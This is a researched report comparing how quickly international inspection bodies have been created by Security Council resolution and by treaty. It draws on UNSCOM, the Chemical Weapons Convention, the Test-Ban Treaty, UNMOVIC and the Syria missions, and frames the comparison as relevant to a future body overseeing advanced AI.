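# Founding an international oversight body by Security Council resolution or by treaty: how long each takes, and what that means for AI

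## The two ways of founding a body and how to measure the time each takes

An international oversight body is an organisation through which states check whether governments, or the firms and laboratories under them, follow a set of rules. Its staff collect declarations, run monitoring equipment and inspect sites. States have founded such bodies mainly by either a resolution of the UN Security Council, a fifteen-member organ that can bind every UN member, or a treaty that governments negotiate, sign and ratify.

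On 3 April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. A new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), began its first chemical weapons inspection 67 days later, going by the dates in the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology. Diplomats in Geneva put chemical weapons on their agenda in August 1968, but the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) did not come into force until April 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force thirty years later, although 179 states have ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

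Anyone who wants an international body to oversee advanced AI has to ask which of these speeds is achievable. The raw figures are a poor guide, because the periods they measure begin and end with different kinds of event.

### The Security Council route

The Council takes its powers from the United Nations Charter. Before it can take binding measures under Chapter VII, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the finding is a political judgement by the Council's members at the time.

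Article 41 then allows measures short of armed force. Its examples are economic sanctions, cutting transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic relations. Inspection is not among them, but the list begins with "These may include", which leaves room for other measures. Article 29 lets the Council create "such subsidiary organs as it deems necessary", which exist by the Council's decision and have no treaty of their own. The United Nations' *Subsidiary Organs* overview covers commissions, sanctions committees, international tribunals and peacekeeping operations.

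Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. They consented to this when they joined, so the Council does not need their consent again for each new body. Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through Chapter VII enforcement measures. A government subject to such a measure cannot lawfully turn inspectors away on the ground that its laboratories are a domestic matter.

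The voting rule in Article 27 limits this power. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and, on anything beyond procedure, "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Read literally, the rule requires all five to vote in favour, but in practice an abstention does not block a decision. The UN press release *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999) reports that the Council founded UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, under Chapter VII by eleven votes to none with four abstentions. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes that France, Russia and China were among those abstaining. The resolution therefore passed with the votes of two permanent members and nine elected ones, though a vote against from any of the five permanent members would have blocked it.

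No step in this procedure has to take long. Article 28 requires every Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so the Council can meet whenever it needs to. It can also set short deadlines. In *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire, the Council gave the Secretary-General three days to submit a plan for observers on the border between Iraq and Kuwait. But inspectors still need the host state to let them in, whatever Article 25 requires of it. The Council made the formal ceasefire depend on Iraq's acceptance of the terms, and its president confirmed that Iraq had met this condition in a letter to Iraq, printed in the United Nations record for April 1991.

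### The treaty route

Treaty makers start without any consent given in advance. The legal terms for what they do come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty on how states make treaties. (It needed ten years and eight months to come into force itself, from May 1969 to January 1980.)

Before a treaty can be drafted, some forum has to agree to negotiate it. This stage can take years, and the Vienna Convention has no rules for it. Chemical weapons were negotiated in what is now called the Conference on Disarmament, which meets in Geneva and decides by consensus. According to Bernauer (1990), *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, its members discussed the subject only in plenary meetings and informal consultations until March 1980, when they set up a working group. In 1984 they gave the group's successor a mandate to work out the whole convention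 "except for its final drafting". Most delegations wanted to remove those words because they saw them as a sign of weak commitment, but the United States in particular opposed changing the mandate, and the words were still there at the end of 1989. The Conference also sat for only about six months a year, while the Security Council is always in session.

Once negotiators have a text, they adopt it. The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the formal act that settles the form and content of a proposed treaty. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of all the states that took part in the drafting. At an international conference, it instead requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. The choice of rule can determine whether there is a treaty at all. Negotiations on the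 test ban ended in Geneva on 9 August 1996 without consensus. The UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international medical movement against nuclear weapons.

Adopting a treaty does not bind any state to its duties, and signing it usually doesn't either. States can agree that signature alone will commit them (Article 12), but treaties that send inspectors into other countries normally also require ratification. In that case, a signature expresses a state's willingness to continue the treaty-making process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* published by the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate. The signatory's one duty under Article 18 is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not become a party.

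Ratification is a state's final consent to be bound by a treaty. A government typically seeks approval at home, often from its legislature, and then deposits a formal document with the treaty's depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the official record. Legislators can reject a treaty even after a president has signed it, as the United States Senate did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1999.

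A treaty enters into force when its own conditions are met. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets negotiators set any conditions they like, but if they set none, every negotiating state must consent first. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications, from any states, followed by a 180-day wait. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states. Negotiators can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force (Article 25).

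Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A Security Council decision binds even governments that oppose it, and this is the largest legal difference between the two routes.

Then the agency has to start work, and somebody has to hire inspectors and write their procedures. The CWC's signatories gave this job to a temporary preparatory commission, which laid the groundwork between 1993 and 1997, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, records that the OPCW, the permanent agency, came into being when the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997. Disarmament Diplomacy's *CWC Conference* (1997) reports that the OPCW's inaugural meeting opened in The Hague a week later.

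### Five milestones

To compare a resolution with a treaty, one needs events that occur on both routes. Five will do.

| Milestone | Council route | Treaty route |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | The war, attack or discovery that brings the matter before the Council | The event or decision that puts the matter before a negotiating forum |
| Agreed text | The Council votes through the resolution | Negotiators or an assembly adopt the treaty |
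| Legal existence | The resolution, or a follow-up decision under it, creates the organ | The treaty enters into force and its permanent agency comes into being |
| First inspection | Inspectors examine a real site under their mandate | The same |
| Full operation | The body carries out all its main tasks, including long-term monitoring | The same |

A body founded by Security Council resolution can legally exist on the day the text is agreed or within a few weeks. With a treaty, signature and ratification come between the agreed text and the body's legal existence, and these steps take up most of the wait after adoption.

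On either route, a body can carry out its first inspection long before it is fully operational. The Council did not approve a plan for long-term monitoring in Iraq until 11 October 1991, four months after UNSCOM's first chemical inspection, and according to the United Nations chronology, Iraq called the plan unlawful that same month.

The milestones need not come in order, either. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the CTBT's organisation already runs a global network to detect nuclear explosions, although the treaty meant to found it has never entered into force. Its staff have practised on-site inspections, for example in Jordan in 2014. By the definitions above, the organisation has done much of the work of full operation, but it does not yet legally exist under the treaty and has not carried out a first inspection.

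"Triggering event" is the loosest of the five, since people can nearly always point to an earlier one.

### Where the count starts

The CWC shows how much depends on that choice. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, dates the arrival of chemical weapons on the Geneva agenda to 15 August 1968 and the working group to 17 March 1980. Counting to entry into force on 29 April 1997 gives:

- almost 29 years from the first talks in 1968
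- about 17 years from the working group in 1980
- just over 4 years from signature on 13 January 1993

Reputable sources disagree about when negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention began. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 1968. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* (2024) gives 1980, and UNODA's figure of "12 years of negotiations" fits a start in 1980 and an adopted text in September 1992. Neither date is wrong. Bernauer judged that until 1979 states did not pursue the ban systematically or with the necessary determination, which is a good reason to count from 1980 when measuring how long negotiation takes. Counting from 1968 measures how long the world waited for a result after governments had recognised the problem.

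Whatever rule one picks for when to start counting has to apply to the Council too. The popular comparison of 67 days with 29 years is uneven because it counts the whole treaty process but only the last part of the Council's, starting from an agreed text for UNSCOM. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population during the war of 1980 to 1988, as SIPRI notes. If the count starts with those attacks, the Council took years to send inspectors, and it sent them only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost a war.

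A fairer comparison times both routes from the date the text was agreed. UNSCOM then took 67 days to reach its first chemical inspection, while the CWC took almost four years and eight months, from 3 September 1992 to 29 April 1997, just to enter into force. The Council route is still much faster, but the gap is much smaller than when the count starts earlier.

### Time before agreement and time after it

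These dates reflect both the time spent getting the necessary states to agree and the time the route takes once they do. The rules determine which states are necessary. A Council decision requires nine members in favor and no permanent member opposed, a Conference on Disarmament decision requires every member to agree, and the CTBT's entry into force requires all 44 named states.

Almost all of the CTBT's thirty-year delay comes from governments' unwillingness to ratify it. Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, that the United States, Russia and China are among the nuclear-armed countries refusing to ratify. The delay therefore tells us very little about how fast a treaty could enter into force if those governments wanted it.

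The CWC contains both kinds. According to the FAS timeline, the chairman of the talks released a draft final text on 22 June 1992 and the United States accepted it on 23 July. The Conference adopted the convention on 3 September, 73 days after the draft. That is close to UNSCOM's 67 days, though the chairman could draw on more than a decade of drafting. SIPRI attributes the final agreement to the threat of chemical warfare in the Gulf War, after US–Soviet talks between 1986 and 1991 had given the negotiations new momentum. The text was completed quickly after governments had become more willing to agree.

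Ratification is harder to classify because it is part procedure and part persuasion. A signature is not final consent, so some of the persuasion still happens after signing, in national capitals rather than Geneva. The CWC went to the US Senate in November 1993, and the United States ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force. The formalities therefore required at most the four years between signature and entry into force, and probably much less.

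Persuasion takes time on the Council as well. UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and the Council passed the resolution founding UNMOVIC a year later, after the United States had helped to soften the draft to meet French and Russian concerns, according to the Washington Institute. Some proposed bodies are never founded, and the United Nations overview has a separate heading for them, "Subsidiary Organs Proposed but Not Established". These proposals, including any that were vetoed, have no founding date, so an average of founding times leaves them out and makes the Council look quicker than it is.

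The two routes also differ in how much anyone can shorten the time spent persuading governments. The Charter fixes which five Council members hold a veto, but treaty negotiators choose how many ratifications to require and from whom, so they decide which governments can delay the treaty.

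## UNSCOM in 1991: from the end of fighting to the first inspections

UNSCOM began its first chemical inspection 67 days after the Security Council's vote, but the whole process took longer. The Council's members had already taken 34 days to reach that vote after the fighting in the Gulf War stopped. Besides a search for existing weapons, they wanted UNSCOM to monitor Iraqi industry indefinitely so that Iraq could not rebuild what it had given up, and UNSCOM did not have that monitoring system working until the autumn of 1994.

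### From the end of the war to the first inspections

UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* and the UN Security Council's official record date most of the steps.

| Date in 1991 | Step | Days since fighting stopped | Days since Resolution 687 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Fighting stops | 0 | |
| 2 March | Council adopts Resolution 686 | 2 | |
| 3 April | Council adopts Resolution 687 | 34 | 0 |
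| 6 April | Iraq accepts it | 37 | 3 |
| 11 April | Council president confirms the formal ceasefire | 42 | 8 |
| 18 April | Secretary-General proposes the commission | 49 | 15 |
| 19 April | Council agrees to it | 50 | 16 |
| 22 April | UN announces Rolf Ekéus as its head | 53 | 19 |
| 14 May | UN and Iraq agree on inspectors' rights | 75 | 41 |
| 15 May | First nuclear inspection begins | 76 | 42 |
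| 17 May | Secretary-General submits the disarmament plan | 78 | 44 |
| 9 June | First chemical inspection begins | 101 | 67 |
| 17 June | Council adopts Resolution 699, on who pays | 109 | 75 |
| 30 June | First missile inspection begins | 122 | 88 |

Resolution 686 set terms for ending hostilities, including the return of captured people and property. The Council turned to weapons a month later in Resolution 687, which American, British and French diplomats drafted, according to Boothby (1998), in the *Yale-UN Oral History*. Derek Boothby, a former Royal Navy officer, worked in the UN's disarmament department. In late March, a contact at the British mission showed him the draft's page on inspections in confidence, and his department head told him to drop his other work and prepare for them. The UN therefore had somebody working on the inspectorate before the inspectorate had any legal basis.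 Boothby's account fits a head start of four to eleven days, but the exact length is uncertain because he was speaking seven years later and misdated the vote to about 28 March.

The Security Council adopted the resolution by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. The resolution gave Iraq 15 days to declare its weapons, and Iraq submitted an incomplete list on the last day. The Secretary-General had 45 days to produce a plan for disarming Iraq and produced one on the forty-fourth. A plan for long-term monitoring was due within 120 days.

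Much of the work also overlapped. The first nuclear inspectors were already in Iraq when the Secretary-General sent the disarmament plan to the Council. The nuclear and chemical teams had both entered Iraq before the Council decided, in Resolution 699, that Iraq was liable for the full cost.

One of UNSCOM's first tasks was to draft an agreement with Iraq on what inspectors could do, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). The agreement, an exchange of letters, allowed inspectors to visit any site without notice, copy records, interview people and take samples out of the country. UNMOVIC says the two sides agreed on 14 May and finalised the letters on 18 May, while UNSCOM's chronology says the letters were in force on 14 May. On either date, UNSCOM had these rights within a month of being set up.

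### Why the founding date varies

Some accounts date UNSCOM to 3 April and others to 19 April. In paragraph 9 of Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April, the Council asked the Secretary-General for a plan to form the commission rather than creating it directly. He sent his proposal on 18 April, and the Council's president replied by letter the next day, without a second Council vote. UNSCOM therefore came into legal existence 16 days after the Council agreed on the resolution's text.

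Ekéus was a Swedish diplomat who had twice chaired the chemical weapons negotiations in Geneva. Sources disagree on when he was appointed. Boothby remembered it as around 12 April. Britain's Iraq Inquiry gives 15 April, with Ekéus starting work on the 24th. The United Nations press release, *Secretary-General appoints Heads of Special Commission* (1991), is dated 22 April. According to *United Nations Special Commission*, UNSCOM's official account of its history, the Secretary-General appointed him only after the Council had accepted the proposal on the 19th, and named the other 20 members on 1 May.

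These dates are mostly consistent if the Secretary-General picked Ekéus in mid-April but delayed the formal appointment until the Council had agreed to create the commission. This is a guess, but a ten-day spread doesn't change the comparison with treaties that take years.

### What made it fast

Iraq was in no position to bargain because it had lost the war, coalition troops were still on its territory, and an embargo stopped it from selling oil. The coalition intended to leave once UN observers had deployed along the border with Kuwait. Under Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports would lapse once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for the war's victims and agreed that Iraq had carried out the weapons provisions. Ekéus (2000), in the *Yale-UN Oral History*, said he had rushed to start because each day of the embargo cost Iraq $30 million.

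The permanent members also agreed with one another. Three wrote the resolution and all five voted for it. Boothby recalled that, just after the Cold War, the Council's members were rediscovering the UN and no longer expected vetoes. Cuba voted against the resolution, and in a forum that decides by consensus, its objection alone could have stopped the text.

No government had to ratify anything, with the partial exception of Iraq, which had to accept the resolution to get a formal ceasefire and did so through a process much like ratification. Its National Assembly accepted the resolution on 6 April, three days after the Security Council adopted it, while Iraq was under an embargo and foreign troops were in the country. Iraq's ruling Revolutionary Command Council then made that decision binding in Iraqi law. On 8 April the Security Council's president confirmed with Iraq's representative that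 the acceptance was unqualified. Ekéus thought the formal acceptance valuable. In an interview for the *Yale-UN Oral History*, Ekéus (1998) described it as adding a kind of contract to Iraq's duties as a UN member, which also made it harder for the Security Council to change the terms later.

The Council's members also kept committees out of the work. Ekéus explained that an ordinary UN chairman has to negotiate agreement among a body's members, but that he, as Executive Chairman, could decide on operations himself. The Council gave the task of nuclear inspections to the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) personally rather than to the agency, whose governing board and general conference could have started negotiating over the details. The Council's president and the Secretary-General settled follow-up questions by letter, usually within a day, as they had done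 twice in the previous ten days for the border observers.

#### Borrowed expertise

The nuclear inspection came first, on day 42. The IAEA already had inspectors, procedures and experience of visiting Iraqi reactors. UNMOVIC notes that no international system of on-site inspection existed in the other fields in 1991. The chemical inspection followed on day 67. The United Nations chronology dates the first missile inspection to day 88 and shows a biological team at work in Iraq by 2 August, day 121.

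That order roughly matches how much expertise UNSCOM could borrow in each field. No inspectorate existed for chemical weapons, but specialists had spent the 1980s advising delegations in Geneva, and some governments had already run mock inspections to prepare for a treaty. In another *Yale-UN Oral History* session (1998), Ekéus said he knew practically every chemical weapons expert and recruited from that group. There were so few biological specialists that he could use each of them only a couple of times. Only a handful of major powers had experts on long-range missiles, and China declined to lend any.

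The availability of experts can't be the whole explanation. Washington was pressing for the nuclear inspection because it believed that Iraqis were moving equipment out of their main research centre, and Iraq had declared that it had no biological weapons programme. Together, these would have put the nuclear team first and the biological team last, whichever experts were available.

Still, much of UNSCOM's speed on chemical weapons came from the slow treaty talks. UNMOVIC records that UNSCOM recruited its inspectors mainly from national laboratories and the expert advisers to delegations at the Conference on Disarmament. UNSCOM's chairman came from the same talks. UNSCOM could assemble a chemical team in weeks because governments had been paying specialists to work on chemical inspection for years. A Council body in a field without such specialists would probably have started more slowly,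 as UNSCOM did with biology.

Governments kept paying the inspectors they lent to UNSCOM. Ewen Buchanan, who joined in 1995 through the British Foreign Office, said in the *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001) that the Foreign Office paid his salary. The professional staff were all lent this way, while the UN paid the secretaries, accountants and travel clerks. The UN also gave inspectors in Iraq about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs. Governments provided equipment too: gas masks and protective suits from France, computers from Britain, laboratory equipment from the United States, and helicopter support from Germany. According to UNSCOM, this help was worth about twice its cash spending of $25–30 million a year.

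The arrangement let UNSCOM avoid the slow process of creating and advertising posts. UNSCOM also stayed small, with 35 staff in New York, 23 in Bahrain and 77 in Baghdad in December 1993.

#### Borrowed rooms and a hired aeroplane

By Boothby's account, the UN's ordinary procedures nearly slowed all this down in April 1991. Officials told him that headquarters had no free offices and that he should look for premises outside, which would have meant tenders and a committee. When Robert Gallucci, the American who became UNSCOM's deputy head, asked for space, the UN's financial controller offered his own office for the two weeks he would be travelling. Boothby found some empty rooms on the thirtieth floor and moved in, reasoning that telephone engineers and furniture would follow.

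The first nuclear team, about forty people, needed transport, money and protection from unexploded bombs. The British, American and French armed forces all refused to send bomb disposal experts into Baghdad so soon after the war. The UN hired an American company instead, and when its insurer demanded an extra $50,000 just before departure, Ekéus agreed to pay. The UN chartered a Romanian airliner because it could not use a plane from a coalition country. Britain delivered eight Land Rovers, with their gun turrets removed, to the Iraqi border, and UN staff in Baghdad found drivers to bring them the rest of the way. Boothby carried $50,000 in cash in a briefcase for whatever else came up.

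These shortcuts worked because three powerful governments wanted an inspection quickly, and UN officials expected them to complain within a day or two if nothing happened. The shortcuts did not depend on the Council's legal powers, so a treaty body with similar backing could take them too, though it would normally have had years to prepare and so would need them less.

### The monitoring plan

Progress was much slower once UNSCOM needed Iraq's continuing cooperation. Ordinary factories can make both pesticides and nerve agents, so the Council had asked for long-term monitoring of what Iraqi industry produced. It approved the monitoring plan in Resolution 715 on 11 October 1991, 191 days after Resolution 687.

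The plan was legally binding at once, but Iraq refused to recognise it. In his *Letter dated 4 December 1991 from the Executive Chairman*, Ekéus reported that Iraq had sent some information but had not yet acknowledged its obligations. He considered this acknowledgement very important for starting monitoring. According to UNSCOM's chronology, Iraq did not accept Resolution 715 until 26 November 1993, 777 days after the Council adopted it.

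According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994), UNSCOM then moved most of its resources to monitoring and took on more staff in New York. It had carried out 44 inspections in the 30 months before Iraq's acceptance, and carried out or began 29 in the ten months after, all but five of them to set up monitoring.

Setting up the monitoring was laborious. Teams visited each site to decide whether it needed watching, and how. They tagged equipment that had both civilian and military uses, installed sensors, and wrote a file for every site. UNSCOM expected to need about 30 files for missiles, 50 for chemicals and 75 for biology. Monitoring took inspectors into industries they had never visited. Staff on loan could no longer cover all of them, so UNSCOM had to hire specialists from private companies for some. It also needed a permanent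 centre in Baghdad. Iraq did the building work, which the UN said sped things up considerably.

The first resident monitoring team, for missiles, started work on 17 August 1994, and a chemical team arrived on 2 October. On 7 October the Secretary-General reported that the system was "provisionally operational", although the first biological team had yet to arrive. The earliest defensible start date for the system as a whole is therefore 7 October 1994, 1,283 days after Resolution 687.

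| Stage of the monitoring system | Days |
|---|---|
| From Resolution 687 to an approved plan | 191 |
| From the approved plan to Iraq's acceptance | 777 |
| From Iraq's acceptance to provisional operation | 315 |

Iraq's refusal accounts for about 60 per cent of the delay. Without it, the other two stages would still have taken 506 days, or nearly 17 months. They might have taken longer, because UNSCOM did preparatory work while it waited, including surveillance flights by its own aerial inspection team from June 1992. If Iraq had cooperated, monitoring would have been working by around late 1992 instead of 1994, but it would still have taken more than seven times as long to set up as the first chemical inspection.

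In Resolution 715, the Council called for a mechanism to track sales to Iraq of goods with possible weapons uses. It did not approve the mechanism until March 1996, and tracking took effect on 1 October 1996, almost five years after the resolution.

### Money

The Council funded UNSCOM outside the UN's regular budget, which the General Assembly controls. Ekéus believed that the United States in particular wanted to avoid a political argument in the Assembly and the cumbersome procedures of its budget committee. Separate funding also meant that the wider UN membership could not tell UNSCOM whom to employ.

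The Council's members expected Iraq to pay for UNSCOM out of its oil revenue, but there were no oil sales to draw on, so UNSCOM used frozen Iraqi assets and donations. By December 1991 it depended on donations from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and Ekéus warned that the cash shortage would become critical early in 1992. The Council arranged a larger transfer of frozen assets that year, from which UNSCOM received roughly $60 million, by Buchanan's estimate. When that ran out after three or four years, UNSCOM again asked governments for money, mostly in the Gulf.

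UNSCOM had no steady income until Iraq began selling oil under UN supervision in December 1996, more than five and a half years after the commission started operating. Bypassing the Assembly had helped it start quickly, but its chairman spent a good part of his time raising money. Buchanan remembered him complaining that nobody had mentioned this when he took the job.

### How long people thought it would take

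Nearly everyone expected the job to be short. The Council allowed 45 days for a plan, then another 45 days after it approved the plan for forming the commission and for Iraq to hand over its chemical and biological weapons. On that timetable Iraq would have surrendered them by late summer 1991 at the latest, unless the Council had been very slow to approve the plan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ* also says the UN expected disarmament to be smooth and quick. But Boothby, who was considering how much office space to get, assumed the work would take at least a couple of years.

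Ekéus estimated that UNSCOM would need six months. He reasoned that Iraq would gladly trade its remaining weapons for the right to sell oil again, so disarmament would be a technical matter. UNSCOM existed for eight years and eight months, until the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC on 17 December 1999.

In an interview with the Arms Control Association, *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*, Ekéus said that eliminating the weapons could still have taken about six months, as he had estimated, if Iraq's leaders had decided to give them up for good. That may be right, though nobody got to test it. The estimate is harder to believe for monitoring, which he had also hoped to design and launch within the six months. The Council approved the monitoring plan eight days short of six months after it agreed to set up UNSCOM, and once Iraq did accept the plan, the system took ten more months to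 build.

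## How long the Security Council has taken in other cases

UNSCOM was faster than most bodies the Security Council has founded. Among the seven in this table, only the chemical weapons mission to Syria in 2013 started work sooner after the Council's vote. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, took almost three years to carry out its first inspection.

| Body | Trigger | Resolution | First real work | Trigger to vote | Vote to first work |
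|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria chemical weapons mission | Ghouta attack, 21 August 2013 | 2118, 27 September 2013 | First site visit, 6 October 2013 | 37 days | 9 days |
| UNSCOM | Gulf War fighting stops, 28 February 1991 | 687, 3 April 1991 | First chemical inspection, 9 June 1991 | 34 days | 67 days |
| Counter-Terrorism Committee | Attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | 1373, 28 September 2001 | First national reports due, 27 December 2001 | 17 days | 90 days |
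| Joint Investigative Mechanism | Chemical attacks in the Syrian war | 2235, 7 August 2015 | Full operation, 13 November 2015 | No clear start | 98 days |
| 1540 Committee | American proposal, 23 September 2003 | 1540, 28 April 2004 | First national reports due, 28 October 2004 | 218 days | 183 days |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | War in the former Yugoslavia, from 1991 | 827, 25 May 1993 | First indictment, 7 November 1994 | About two years | 531 days |
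| UNMOVIC | UNSCOM leaves Iraq, December 1998 | 1284, 17 December 1999 | First inspection, 27 November 2002 | About a year | 1,076 days |

"First real work" means different things in different rows. For a court, which doesn't inspect anything, it means the first indictment, and two of the committees only read reports. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so an average would mean little. The delays before and after the vote had different causes, so it is more useful to look at them separately.

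### The wait for a vote

The Council acted fastest after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Seventeen days later it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to stop the financing of terrorism and deny terrorists safe haven. The resolution also set up the Counter-Terrorism Committee to monitor how states carried it out.

The shock made the Council's members want to act, and existing treaties helped them prepare a long list of legal duties in under three weeks. The United Nations' *Addressing Security Council, Secretary-General Calls on Counter-Terrorism Committee to Develop Long-Term Strategy* (2002) summarises a briefing by Jeremy Greenstock, the British diplomat who chaired the committee. He said the resolution drew on the wording of twelve existing conventions against terrorism, which the whole UN membership had negotiated. Its drafters used the results of slow treaty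 negotiations, much as UNSCOM had used chemical weapons specialists from the talks in Geneva.

A shock has much less effect while the permanent members disagree. Syria's civil war had killed more than 100,000 people in two and a half years before the chemical attack on the Ghouta area of Damascus on 21 August 2013. Russia moved to block Council action on Syria ten times in the war's first six years, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*.

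In September 2013, though, Russia and the United States agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons. According to the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), they reached the agreement on 14 September, 24 days after the attack, and the Council adopted Resolution 2118 thirteen days later. Most of the wait was therefore for these two permanent members to reach a deal, which they negotiated in Geneva rather than in the Council.

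The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, seven months after President George W. Bush proposed it to the UN General Assembly in September 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* reports that American officials spent nearly three months drafting it, three more persuading the other permanent members, and one persuading the rest of the Council. In early 2004, it became public that the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a nuclear smuggling ring. Bush repeated his call that February, but the Council took more than two further months to vote.

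The negotiators changed the text to win agreement. China had the word "interdiction" removed because it distrusted an American-led scheme for intercepting suspect shipments. Pakistan had no veto but won a clarification that the resolution applied only to the future, which protected it from demands over the Khan network. The Americans also wanted the vote held before Pakistan took over the Council's rotating presidency in May.

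No shock prompted the Council to create UNMOVIC, and the permanent members did not agree on it. After UNSCOM left Iraq, the Council asked a panel under Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, to review its options. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, the panel reported in March 1999 that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone but that some monitoring by inspectors was still necessary. The Council took nearly nine more months to vote on UNMOVIC.

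The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* describes the dispute behind this delay. The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq finish disarming, while France and Russia wanted to lift the economic sanctions. The compromise left important terms to be settled later, including which disarmament tasks remained and what it would mean for Iraq to have "cooperated in all respects". Even so, France, Russia and China abstained. The Council's procedure allowed a vote on any day of that year, so the delay came from disagreement among its members.

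### From the vote to the first work

After a vote, a body moved faster if it already had staff and if its target could not keep them out. Both were true of the Syria mission.

The OPCW, the agency of the chemical weapons treaty, had employed inspectors since 1997. On 27 September 2013 its Executive Council set deadlines for destroying Syria's chemical weapons, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 2118 later that day. Nineteen OPCW staff reached Damascus on 1 October with 16 UN staff, who mostly worked in logistics and security. The OPCW's *News release from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2013) puts the number of UN staff at 14. On 6 October, under OPCW supervision, Syrian personnel began cutting up warheads, bombs and mixing equipment with torches and angle grinders.

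The Secretary-General did not propose a formal joint mission until the next day. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission says it came into existence on 16 October, ten days after the destruction had begun. The Secretary-General credited the quick deployment to close collaboration between the OPCW and the UN and to Syria's cooperation. The two organisations had signed a general agreement on working together in 2001 and one on security in 2011, and he could draw $2 million from a reserve for unforeseen expenses without waiting for a budget. Syria had joined the CWC on 14 September, while facing the threat of American air strikes.

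The agency the Council sent arrived four days after the vote partly because treaty negotiators had already spent decades creating it, and the government receiving it had just accepted the treaty.

Two years later the Council founded the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who had used chemical weapons in the Syrian war. The new body had to find its own staff. The Council voted unanimously to create it on 7 August 2015, in *Resolution 2235 (2015)*. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, sent his recommendations on 27 August, and the Council authorised them on 10 September. Ban's *Letter dated 9 November 2015 from the Secretary-General* (2015) reported that he had appointed three leaders on 24 September and that full operations would begin on 13 November. That is 98 days from the vote to full operations for a specialised investigative team, even with the permanent members in agreement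 and money again available from the reserve.

The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) was slower because the UN had to build a court. *Resolution 857 (1993)* dates the UN Security Council's earlier resolution on the subject to February 1993, three months before the Council founded the tribunal. The Council considered nominations for judges in August, and the General Assembly elected them in September. The Council did not appoint the prosecutor who would bring the first cases until July 1994. The tribunal issued its first indictment that November and opened its first trial on 7 May 1996, almost three years after the founding vote. That vote was unanimous, so disagreement about whether to have a tribunal cannot explain the delay.

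UNMOVIC had most of its structure within six months of the resolution that created it. The Council had asked the Secretary-General to appoint a chairman within 30 days, and it approved his choice, Hans Blix, after 41 days. Blix, a former head of the IAEA, started work on 1 March 2000. UNMOVIC submitted its organisational plan in April, had it approved about a week later, and issued its first report on 1 June.

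The Council also kept tighter control than it had over UNSCOM. It wanted the staff to be UN civil servants instead of specialists on loan from governments, and it reserved the right to approve the organisational plan and the later work programme. The Washington Institute thought the emphasis had moved from controlling Iraq to supervising the chairman.

But Iraq would not let the inspectors in, and it had less reason to give way than in 1991. Blix, quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, wrote that the sanctions were eroding and that Iraq was using the proceeds of UN-supervised oil sales to place huge purchase orders for political benefit. Greenstock told the inquiry that in 2000 the Council was "largely exhausted with the subject". At the end of that year, Lauria (2000) reported for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that the resolution had "only minimally been implemented".

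The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam* describes how the stalemate ended. Talks on the inspectors' return failed in March, May and July 2002. On 12 September, Bush told the General Assembly that the UN must enforce its resolutions on Iraq, and strongly implied that the United States would act if the UN did not. Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors four days later. The Council strengthened the inspectors' powers in Resolution 1441 on 8 November, and inspections resumed 19 days later, on 27 November.

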